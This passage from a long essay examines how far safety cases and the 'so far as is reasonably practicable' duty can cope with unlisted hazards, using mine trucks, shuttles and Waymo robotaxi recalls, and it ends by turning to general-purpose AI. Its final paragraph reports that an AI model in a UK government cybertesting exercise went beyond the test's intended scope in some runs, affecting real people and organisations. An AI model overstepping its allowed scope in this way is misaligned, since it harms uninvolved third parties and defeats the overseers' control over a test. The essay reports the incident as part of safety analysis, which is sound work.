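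The last failure is legal. Under section 18 of the Australian model Act and Baker v Quantum, a duty holder is responsible only for what it knew or ought reasonably to have known. A mine that has searched as well as any reasonable mine would can therefore meet its duty even if *U* is large. If only 20 people work near the trucks, the listed hazards put each worker at the tolerability limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. If *U* adds another 0.01 deaths a year, each worker's true risk is 1.5 in 1,000, but the safety case would not show that it is over the limit.

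### Endless hazards without endless risk

Even if a system has infinitely many hazards, fixing a finite number of them can leave only a small fraction of the total hazard frequency. Suppose the engineers number the hazards from most to least common, and the frequency of hazard number *k* is proportional to 1/*k*². The values of 1/*k*² for all the hazards add up to about 1.645, and those after the first 1,000 add up to about 0.001. If the developer fixes the 1,000 most common hazards, about 0.06% of the total frequency is left.

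If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/*k*^1.1, the whole list adds up to about 10.6 and everything after the first 1,000 adds up to about 5.0, so 47% of the total is left after the same amount of work.

| Hazards fixed, commonest first | Share left if frequency falls as 1/*k*² | Share left if it falls as 1/*k*^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 24% |

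The slower decline is an example of a *heavy tail*, in which many rare events together make up a large part of the total. To reduce the remainder to 1%, the developer would have to fix about 60 hazards on the steeper curve and more than fifty billion billion on the flatter one. These are shares of frequency, so the remaining share of risk is larger if the rare hazards kill more people each time.

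Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that driverless cars may face a heavy tail of rare hazards. His talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), compares two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. In both, the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise the car meets. In the first world, the car meets each kind about ten times and, with luck, the developer fixes them all. In the second, the car meets only 1% of the kinds, and after the fixes a surprise still comes every 1.01 million miles.

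The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a developer who only drives the car and fixes the failures that occur may never reach acceptable safety. The car would also need a way to detect that it has met something new.

It is less certain that hazards on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution. One of Koopman's slides has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) share his concern and call the "long-tail challenge" a critical bottleneck, but this is expert opinion and nobody has measured the distribution. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is evidence against the most pessimistic version. That figure includes crashes from unlisted causes, so the tail cannot be heavy enough to cancel the benefit on the roads where Waymo drives. It does not settle the question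 for deaths, or for cities with weather the cars have not driven in.

### Counting the surprises seen only once

A developer can partly work out which of Koopman's worlds it is in from its own trial records. Suppose a trial of 10 million kilometres produces 500 surprises, and 300 are of kinds that occur only once in the record. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 300 divided by 500, or 60%. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

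Any of the 500 surprises, had it come last, would have been new at that point only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 300 of them. If the developer now fixes every kind it has seen, and every fix works, only new kinds will remain, and it should expect a surprise about every 33,000 kilometres instead of every 20,000.

Koopman's two worlds would each produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so the total does not distinguish them, but the number of kinds seen only once does. In the world with 100 kinds, almost none would be seen only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be, and the estimate would be about 99%.

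The method depends on several assumptions that a trial can easily break. It treats surprises as independent draws from one unchanging source, so a trial in Phoenix gives no estimate for driving in snow, and a software update partly resets the count. The test team must notice every surprise, including those that end harmlessly, and leave the software unchanged while counting. If engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as it appears, every kind will appear once and the estimate will be 100%, whatever the true value.

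The most awkward assumption is that everybody agrees on what a "kind" is. If one engineer records "pedestrian not detected" and another records "man in grey jacket not detected at dusk beside a white van", the second engineer's record will contain far more singletons. A company could lower its estimate by using broad categories, so it should fix the categories before the trial begins. Even an honest estimate covers only how often to expect something new, not how many people it might kill.

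### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the companion standard to ISO 26262, deals directly with unlisted hazards. In this standard, a *triggering condition* is something in the scene that sets off dangerous behaviour, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, shown here for the hospital shuttle.

| Area | Known to the developer? | Hazardous? | Example |
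|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian waits at the kerb in daylight |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| 3 | No | Yes | A porter tows an empty wheelchair, and the software takes the pair for a parked object |
| 4 | No | No | A man dressed as a statue crosses the road, and the shuttle detects him correctly |

The developer reduces Area 2 by improving the shuttle or restricting where it runs. It reduces Area 3 by searching for unsafe scenarios not yet known, through analysis, simulation and long road trials. An unsafe scenario found in a trial moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an industry body for testing standards, describes the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones.

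Area 3 is close to what *U* measures, and the standard improves on an ordinary hazard log by giving Area 3 a name and a chapter. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for voting has separate chapters for "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)", so a developer cannot present work on one as evidence about the other. The 2022 edition also added a chapter on monitoring for problems once customers are using the vehicle.

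Showing that Area 3 is small enough is difficult, because the developer must again rely on counts of miles and singletons, with the limits of both. If the tail is heavy, the developer may be unable to make Area 3 small enough before the first release. For this reason Koopman and Widen prefer the approach of UL 4600, which allows for considerable uncertainty that may remain at release and requires the company to keep measuring and correcting afterwards. For a SFAIRP argument, the developer would also have to show that reducing Area 3 further was impracticable.

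### Why Waymo's taxis drove past school buses

Hazards that companies discovered only after release are the best test of whether an unlisted hazard was unforeseeable. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped for school buses, then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way and drove on.

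The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and had corrected all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. No car hit anybody, but Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour.

Waymo had clearly identified the hazard, because it had programmed the cars to stop for school buses, but nobody had listed the cause, an interaction between a courtesy feature and a new prediction method. Engineers could have found that too. Applying SACE's analysis of decisions to a car waiting at a school bus leads fairly quickly to the possibility that the software wrongly treats the car as blocking the bus.

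Driving more test miles would have been a poor way to find the fault. NHTSA's *Investigation*, the notice that opened its inquiry, put the fleet's mileage at about two million a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 18 million miles from mid-September to the completion of the fix, or 1.5 million miles per citation. If every occurrence of the fault led to a citation, a million-mile trial of the new software would have had about an even chance of missing it. A few dozen simulated encounters with school buses would have been much cheaper and more likely to reveal it.

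Finding the cause did not remove the hazard. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in America. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The taxi's earlier fault played no part in this incident, since the car did stop and ask.

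In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The calculations about heavy tails assume that a hazard, once found, stays fixed. Koopman doubts this for systems that learn their driving end to end, because it can be hard to tell which training data would correct an unwanted behavior.

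### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo had already listed dark traffic lights as a hazard, and its cars treat them as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

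Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that at about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, the answers came late, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars in the area logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

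The city's transport agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). One stalled Waymo taxi held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

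Waymo called the situation "a novel challenge", but little about it was new:

- Koopman and Widen had asked in 2024 what robotaxis would do if an earthquake cut the power to traffic signals.
- Waymo's rule about asking for confirmation dated from its early deployment, and had already been through smaller power cuts.
- In June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.
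- Waymo's own premises lost power at about 3 p.m. on the day, two hours before the backlog.

Waymo seems to have left off its list the possibility of all the cars asking for help at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and most safety-critical industries routinely look for such failures. The remedies were also inexpensive. By the end of January, Waymo had an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out district so that cars there ask for help less often. Had the SFAIRP duty applied, Waymo would have struggled to argue that the cost of these measures was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It could more easily have argued this about keeping hundreds of spare assistants on duty for a rare power cut.

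Waymo maintains that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its new rules. The city disagrees, and wrote that power cuts and earthquakes "will happen" whether or not companies describe them as edge cases. Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators who had seen a blackout handled badly should demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

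Two more recalls in 2026 concern familiar road hazards. In April, an empty Waymo taxi on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers driving systems going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a flood revealed it. In May, seven taxis drove between cones into closed motorway lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

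All of these hazards were foreseeable. But recalls are a biased sample, because NHTSA normally acts when it can connect a defect to a pattern of incidents, and an accident with a novel cause may happen only once. The cases are good evidence that companies miss hazards they could have listed, but we can't infer much from them about how many hazards nobody could have listed.

### Foreseeable at what level of detail?

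Whether a company ought to have known about a hazard depends heavily on how a court describes it. The same event is obviously foreseeable when described as "a driverless car passes a stopped school bus", but much less so when described as "a new method of predicting intentions causes a courtesy feature to override the rule about school buses".

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines this problem in American negligence law, for AI agents that injure people. The injured person describes the risk in general terms, while the developer describes the exact chain of events. If courts accept the developer's description, an autonomous system's unpredictability protects the developer from liability. Abungu wants courts to decide whether the developer owed a duty by asking whether the category of harm was foreseeable. Developers should not escape liability because a system is hard to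 predict, Abungu argues, since they choose to build such systems, often because they perform better. Courts would still look closely at the facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury.

British criminal law already works somewhat like this. A robotaxi company in Britain, like the installer of the electric gate, could not avoid a trial by arguing that the accident was strange, but it could be acquitted if no reasonable company would have found the cause beforehand.

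That seems fair to the company, since the law can hardly punish people for missing what nobody could have found. But the pedestrian's risk is the same whether or not the company could have known about it, so a regulator should not treat compliance with the duty as a measure of safety.

The rule also has the awkward effect of placing more duties on a developer that searches harder for hazards than its competitors do, like the better-informed employers in Baker v Quantum. The words "ought reasonably to know" prevent deliberate ignorance, but give developers little incentive to search more thoroughly than is usual in the industry.

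### Few kinds of accident, many causes

Much of this problem can be answered well by listing the kinds of accident, which are few even though their causes may be endless. A haul truck can strike or crush somebody, tip over, catch fire, drop its load or block an escape route, and few other kinds of accident are possible. Engineers can argue from physics that such a list is nearly complete, which they could never do for a list of causes. ISO 21448 makes a similar separation, with hazard identification in one chapter and the conditions that trigger the hazards in the next.

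Some measures also work against a kind of accident whatever its cause. A lower speed limit makes a collision less deadly whether the truck missed the worker because of dust, a yellow jacket or something nobody has thought of. A pause after every collision also limits harm whatever the cause, and would probably have prevented the dragging in the Cruise accident. The reply therefore removes much of the first failure, about completeness. It also makes "we could not have foreseen this" a weaker defence, because the company did foresee the kind of accident.

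The shorter list does not remove *U*, because its entries still include it. The frequency of "truck strikes worker" includes strikes from causes that nobody has identified, so engineers who add up only the frequencies of known causes will underestimate it. A company can avoid this error for common accidents by counting outcomes, as Waymo does with injuries, but its vehicles have usually driven too few miles to do this for deaths.

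The mine still needs to know how many deaths its sensor would prevent, which depends on why the trucks fail to detect people. Waymo had listed the kind of accident from the beginning, but after it corrected one cause, one of its taxis passed another school bus for a different reason.

Even a list of the kinds of hazard covers only the harms a company has decided to count. Robotaxi developers thought mainly about collisions, and firefighters had to tell them that a car stopped in front of a fire engine was also a danger. Such a list is nearly sufficient at a fenced mine, where a machine can hurt people in only a handful of ways. It is less sufficient on a city street, where a car can do harm by standing still. An AI agent that can send messages, move money and write software can do harm in ways that physical limits do not narrow to a short list.

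## Can the argument be repaired?

A fence around a mine strengthens the safety argument for its trucks more than another hazard workshop could, because engineers no longer have to predict what a passing cyclist or child might do. The hazard log can never be complete, so engineers and regulators have proposed several other repairs. Most try to reduce *U*, the expected deaths from unlisted hazards, or to detect sooner that *U* is large.

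### Approving one place at a time

Britain's Department for Transport commissioned *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a design for an approval scheme for low-speed driverless vehicles such as shuttles. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA wrote it with the University of York and two other partners. The scheme keeps the operational design domain, which may describe a general type of road, and adds a *target operating domain*, which must identify the actual route or area, for instance by its coordinates. A company that had tested a shuttle only in Greenwich and Coventry could not win approval to run it in Milton Keynes. HORIBA MIRA thought "go-anywhere" approval impracticable for the foreseeable future, because there are too many possible road layouts to identify and test.

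Limiting the vehicle to a fixed route makes testing much more manageable. If eight out of twenty present-or-absent conditions describe the road itself, choosing one stretch of road fixes those eight and cuts the combinations from more than a million to 4,096. The developer tests the vehicle at every point on the route, from every direction of approach, and varies only what can change, such as traffic and weather. Some of these tests can be run in a digital copy of the route, provided the developer shows that the results match those on the real road.

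HORIBA MIRA would not let a company shorten the list further by declaring something outside the domain if the vehicle can be expected to meet it and might have to brake or swerve immediately in response. A shuttle on a university campus therefore has to cope with e-scooters. Its developer may exclude heavy rain, because the shuttle has time to make a controlled stop. The developer may also exclude cars doing 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, but only with evidence that they are rare enough.

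A company that limits its safety argument to one route and then expands to a second town can reuse its analysis of electronic faults, but has to redo most of the whole-vehicle tests and the assessment of the route. In a SFAIRP argument, restricting the route is itself a safety measure, and its cost is the income from journeys the company can no longer sell. That cost is close to nothing for a shuttle that only runs between a station and a hospital, but could be most of a taxi company's income.

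People and weather remain unpredictable even on a fixed route. HORIBA MIRA uses volcanic ash as an example. A company can set an ash limit above which its vehicles stop, but if it has never thought about ash, it will have no limit, tests or planned response. A summer survey of the route will also miss how pedestrians dress in winter. Even a named place can be very large. Waymo's taxis drove past school buses and stalled in a power cut in cities where the company already ran a regular service.

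### Starting from the precautions

Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, who run an engineering consultancy in Melbourne, think engineers start with the wrong question. In *Target Levels of Risk & Safety*, an episode of their podcast, they say that engineers who work to a target level of risk ask whether a danger is bad enough to need action. Under SFAIRP, they argue, engineers should ask, "here's a good idea, why wouldn't we do it?"

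One example is an electricity substation beside a railway. A fault could have sent a dangerous current along the steel rails, though this was unlikely. An engineer with a risk target might have calculated that the chance was low enough and stopped there. The company instead looked for ways to eliminate the danger, and found that the cheapest was to sell the site and buy another down the road.

This approach helps with unlisted hazards because a general measure does not need a scenario to justify it. If a mine cuts its trucks' speed from 40 to 30 km/h, the stopping distance on a dry road falls from 36 metres to 22, and impact energy falls by 44%. Both benefits apply whether the truck failed to detect a worker because of dust or for a reason nobody has imagined.

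The consultants also distrust estimates of likelihood. In *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, Robinson says two risk experts sent to assess the same situation never reach the same answer unless they follow the same process. In *Design Analysis not Risk Analysis*, Robinson and Francis want engineers to work out the consequences first, which they regard as proper science, and then design against the "credible critical" dangers. They believe such a design usually covers the lesser dangers too. They say the regulator of major hazard sites in the state of Victoria has stopped considering likelihood altogether. In a paper on dams, Robinson, Perera and Francis add that the result must not be "prohibitively dangerous".

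Their method still depends on a list of hazards, though. Cranenburgh, summarizing it for Engineers Australia, the profession's national body, describes identifying hazards as the first step. Procter (2019), in *Compliance vs. Due Diligence*, a paper on Australian railways, accepts that there are "essentially infinite ways" for people to come to harm, but still wants a formal argument that the engineers have found every credible, critical hazard. WorkSafe Western Australia says that systematic and detailed hazard identification is the foundation for choosing controls in *Demonstration of risk reduction so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP)* (2024), its guide for oil, gas and geothermal operators. A mine that skipped hazard identification because it preferred to start from precautions would probably have trouble with its regulator.

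A team can at least finish Procter's list, because it starts from who could be hurt and when, and does not attempt to cover every cause. It pairs six groups of people, including maintenance workers and passengers, with seven situations, from construction to emergencies, giving 42 combinations to check. The team then goes through the railway place by place and compares its results with past accidents. Procter argues that courts expect engineers to have made reasonable decisions, not to have been right about everything.

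It is harder to decide how far to take a safety measure. If driving a truck at 30 km/h is safer than at 40, then 20 is safer still, and keeping it parked would prevent collisions altogether. Section 18 of the Australian model Act requires the duty holder to weigh likelihood and harm before cost, so the duty holder cannot lawfully decide how far to go without considering likelihood.

A mine can avoid much of the difficulty by calculating how many deaths a measure would have to prevent before the mine must adopt it. Suppose a 30 km/h zone near the workshops, where most pedestrians are, would cost £150,000 in lost production over ten years. At £2.4 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 3, the mine must create the zone if it would prevent at least 0.021 deaths. The listed hazards alone account for 0.2 deaths over that time, so the zone has to prevent only about a tenth of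 them. Engineers can judge whether it would without listing every reason a truck might hit somebody. They could not do this for a measure whose general effect is unclear, such as adding another million training images.

### A monitor for unfamiliar conditions

One version of the safety monitor in Adelard's templates detects unfamiliar conditions by measuring how much the current camera image differs from the training images. When the difference passes a threshold, the monitor triggers a fallback, usually a stop. A cruder version might measure the dust in the air or check whether the camera and radar agree. In principle this deals with hazards missing from the log, because nobody has to predict a condition if the monitor can detect that it is unfamiliar.

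Suppose *U* at the mine is 0.01 deaths a year. If a monitor detects 80% of the dangerous unfamiliar conditions, and stopping prevents the death in 90% of those cases, *U* falls by 72%, which saves 0.0072 lives a year. But the monitor will also raise false alarms. If each of 30 trucks stops for one false alarm a day, the mine will have about 11,000 unnecessary stops a year. The benefit disappears if one in 1.5 million of these stops kills somebody, perhaps the driver of a water cart following too closely. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but it will then miss more real dangers.

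The 80% is also close to a guess, because engineers can test the monitor only on strange things they have thought of, such as snow, kangaroos and fallen signs. A good result on those tests doesn't show how often the monitor would detect things they haven't thought of.

Koopman and Widen give a deeper reason for doubt. Learned software has trouble recognising that something matters to safety if its training never captured the relevant feature. Their example is the yellow tape around an emergency scene. The software may correctly classify the tape as a thin strip of plastic that could not damage the car, and drive through it. This can happen even if nothing in the image looks unusual, because the software has not learned that the tape means "keep out". A monitor trained on the same images would probably not have learned this either.

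A monitor should therefore use different sensors from the component it checks, and preferably come from a different team. Monitors are most useful against conditions that develop slowly, such as fog or a dirty lens, because an e-scooter that appears suddenly leaves no time for a controlled stop. The mine's operator also needs to know that the trucks can stop safely wherever the alarm sounds.

### Limits that cost cannot override

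A mine operator can meet its SFAIRP duty while the mine's true risk is above the tolerability limit, if no reasonable operator would have found the missing hazards. A cap on total risk that expressly included *U* would close this gap. Nobody can measure *U* in advance, but a regulator could reserve part of the limit for it. With 20 workers and a limit of 1 in 1,000 each, the trucks may cause at most 0.02 deaths a year. If the listed hazards could account for at most half of that, the trucks would pass with the extra sensor (0.008 deaths a year) and fail without it (0.02). Half is arbitrary, but leaving *U* out means reserving nothing for it, which is harder to defend.

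Koopman and Widen want to go further and redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints. A *safety constraint* is any limit that stakeholders place on a system's risk or on some other aspect of it. Sufficient risk reduction would normally be one constraint, and others might limit the danger to each individual or require the vehicle to obey traffic law. A system has acceptable safety only if it meets all of them, so an excellent crash record cannot compensate for violating another constraint. They also broaden "risk" to include patterns of loss, because a series of minor harms that all fall on one neighbourhood may matter more than it would seem from any single incident.

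Among other constraints, Koopman and Widen propose prohibiting unfair transfers of risk. In their paper on net risk, they imagine vehicles that halve total deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. A positive risk balance would allow this, and so would SFAIRP if no further measure were practicable.

They also describe a *risk subsidy*. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might be worse than a person driving the same car, and the comparison with ordinary traffic would hide this. SFAIRP handles this case better than that comparison does, because the company would have to consider the option of keeping the automatic braking and switching off the computer driver.

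Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some constraints might reduce a system's total benefit and possibly even its net safety. A strict rule against transferring risk could keep a vehicle off the road because it slightly increases the danger to motorcyclists, even if it would save 50 lives a year. That may be the right decision, but engineers should not be the ones to make it.

Constraints are attractive for dealing with unlisted hazards mainly because they can describe an outcome without mentioning its causes. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) apply this idea to an autonomous ferry for DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. The ferry must keep a minimum distance from obstacles of any kind. McGeorge and Glomsrud divide this constraint into *contracts*, each of which states what a component guarantees and what it assumes. For example, the navigation computer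 guarantees that the next position is safe, assuming that the sensing system reports every obstacle. For each contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For each link between contracts, they ask whether one component could meet its guarantee and still leave the next component's assumption false.

The first attempt was a single argument for the whole ferry. It needed too many claims and connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other the details. Separate contracts solved this, but they rely on assumptions that unlisted hazards may break. The sensing system's guarantee, for example, assumes that obstacles in the ferry's waters have particular properties and behaviours, which may not be true of a swimmer or a half-sunken container. The list of constraints can also be incomplete, as it was when robotaxi developers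 left out fire crews.

### Releasing in stages

UL 4600 allows for uncertainty at release. But Koopman and Widen explain that it requires the company to track *safety performance indicators* in service and use what it learns to correct the vehicle and the safety case. The company can also start with a few vehicles and add more only while the indicators stay within limits.

The most useful indicators count events that come before any harm. HORIBA MIRA suggests recording every failure to detect a pedestrian, even when the pedestrian does not step into the road. These failures reveal a fault earlier than collisions would, because a collision requires more conditions to coincide.

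Suppose a fault that nobody listed would kill one person every 20 million miles, and the harmless version of the same failure is 200 times as common. A pilot fleet of 50 cars that together drive 2 million miles a year would then have about 20 harmless failures a year and one death every ten years. The chance of a death before the first harmless failure is 1 in 201. Staging also gives a practical answer to when the search for hazards can stop, because the search continues in service and the company expands as new kinds of surprise become rare.

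A car cannot log a pedestrian it has not detected, so people or more powerful software have to review the recordings afterwards. This is expensive, and they will find only the kinds of failure they look for. Some faults will also stay hidden until the fleet is large. For example, fifty cars would never have produced the backlog of requests for help that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

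Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, makes a more fundamental criticism. The article finds that Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first approval framework for automated driving systems, handles opaque technology in three ways. It limits where the vehicles operate, judges how they behave in test scenarios without examining how each component works, and shifts much of the checking to public roads, both before and after approval. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. On this view, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

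This seems to describe staged release accurately. Pedestrians did not agree to take part, and they cannot opt out without staying indoors. But no laboratory could replace the experiment, because nobody can drive hundreds of millions of realistic miles on a test track. It makes more sense to argue about the terms of the experiment. Medical researchers also experiment on people, under rules that include independent review, stopping conditions set in advance, and publication of the results. A robotaxi company could accept similar rules before its first journey. For instance, it could agree to suspend the service after a set number of failures to detect a pedestrian, and let an outside body hold the data.

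Europe is not well prepared to enforce such terms. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion article from the European Transport Safety Council, criticises fragmented national oversight and limited data sharing. The council wants an EU agency to collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Without something like this, Europe is running Eriksson's experiment but not properly collecting the results.

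### Writing down the doubts

Robin Bloomfield, of the Adelard team behind the safety case templates, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, have developed a stricter approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0. The people who write the case look for defeaters, investigate each one, and keep it in the record with the answer. The case is good enough when they are confident that no remaining doubt is credible and serious enough to change the decision. If they cannot resolve a doubt, they have to state it and assess the risk of going ahead anyway.

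The mine cannot honestly claim in its safety case that its hazard log is complete. Assurance 2.0 would not make the log more complete, but it would replace that claim with "the log may be incomplete". This would stay in the safety case as an unresolved doubt, next to the measures that limit its consequences, such as the fence, the slow zone and the monitor. The manager who signs the case would then know what risk the mine is accepting.

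Recording doubts also shows how quickly they accumulate. In the ferry project, McGeorge and Glomsrud assessed their confidence in each piece of evidence and each step of the reasoning, and traced it up to the main claims. Suppose a safety case depends on the answers to 40 doubts, and its writers are 99% confident in each answer. In the worst case the 1% doubts add up, and confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 60%. Even if the doubts are independent, it is only 67%. Long arguments therefore need extremely strong answers, which is a good reason to prefer short ones.

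Recording and answering doubts takes skilled people's time and creates a legal risk. A record of doubts that the company answered is excellent evidence for a defence under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, but if the company ignored a doubt, the record proves that it knew. Company lawyers may well advise engineers to write less, so a regulator that wants honest safety cases should avoid treating every admitted doubt as an offence. The record will also omit any doubt that did not occur to its writers.

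### Should the system wait?

Someone unconvinced by these repairs could refuse to allow deployment until the developer has put a credible limit on *U*. This precautionary policy is simple, and it puts the burden on the company that wants to introduce the danger. Its weakness is that the best evidence about *U* comes from operation, so the policy would ban the system permanently if it required that evidence before deployment.

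Even supporters of precaution do not usually want this. Resnik and Andrews (2023), in *A precautionary approach to autonomous vehicles*, argue that ordinary risk management does not work for highly automated vehicles because it requires reliable probabilities and broad agreement about values, neither of which exists yet. They still think society should pursue the benefits, and they recommend reasonable precautions that deal responsibly with serious risks. They hope society can keep the vehicles within proper boundaries, which they say it failed to do with social media.

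The usual objection to waiting is that human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Koopman and Widen trace one popular version to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which suggested deploying autonomous vehicles once they were 10% safer than people. Waymo's record lends the objection some support. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had roughly 840 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars did, or about 520 more without the correction for unreported crashes. Requiring a limit for *U* before the first driverless mile would not have prevented any of the injuries those human drivers caused.

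But when the service began, nobody knew how good that record would be. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region. A new system would cut deaths to 80 a year if it worked as expected, but there is a 10% chance it has a hidden fault that would raise them to 200.

| Policy for the first year | Deaths without the fault | Deaths with the fault | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 100 |
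| Let the system do 5% of the driving | 99 | 105 | 99.6 |
| Let the system do all the driving | 80 | 200 | 92 |

Full deployment has the lowest expected number of deaths, even when the danger is included. It stops being the best policy if the chance of the fault is above one in six, and nobody can say with confidence before release whether a new system exceeds that threshold. The small trial gives up most of the first year's expected benefit, but it limits the damage from a fault to five extra deaths and gives the company a chance to find the fault before expanding deployment. The argument that delay leads to more deaths is therefore strong against an indefinite ban and much weaker against a year of careful trials.

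Koopman and Widen add that people are likely to react badly to repeated deaths of the same type that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if deaths have fallen overall. Those deaths would also count against the company under SFAIRP, where being safer than human drivers is no defence.

### How the repairs compare

The hospital shuttle could adopt nearly all of these repairs cheaply because it travels slowly on one short route. The first two would be much more expensive for a taxi company, which would have to rely more heavily on monitors and indicators.

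| Repair | What it mends | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a named place | Makes the hazard search smaller and easier to finish | New tests for every place; lost journeys | People, weather and changes to the place |
| Start from precautions | Justifies general measures without a scenario for each | Lost speed or output | How far to take each measure |
| Monitor for unfamiliar conditions | Gives some protection against hazards missing from the log | False alarms and unnecessary stops | Dangers that look familiar; unsafe places to stop |
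| Cap total risk | Stops a company from meeting its duty while the risk is intolerable | Some useful systems may fail | *U* is still an estimate |
| Define safety as constraints | Covers unfair or unlawful outcomes whatever their cause | May reduce the total benefit | Missing constraints and false assumptions |
| Release in stages and watch indicators | Continues the hazard search in service | Slower growth; review of recordings | Faults that appear only in large fleets; the public's consent |
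| Record doubts and answers | Replaces a false claim of completeness with an open doubt | Skilled time; legal exposure | Doubts that occurred to nobody |
| Refuse deployment | Avoids the new risk entirely | Harm from the activity the system would have replaced | How to collect the missing evidence |

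## Does the test work for general-purpose AI systems?

General-purpose AI systems are the hardest case for a SFAIRP argument because they have no fixed task or operating domain, their developers discover some of their abilities only after training, and the harm they could do has no clear upper limit. A mine operator can fence the pit and a shuttle company can keep to one street, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable way to confine it. Developers train these models on a vast range of text and other data, and people then use them to draft contracts, write software or ask about a rash. Companies also run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer and choose their own steps.

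### Outside the test network

An AI agent can go out of bounds even in a laboratory test, where it should be easiest to contain. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off.

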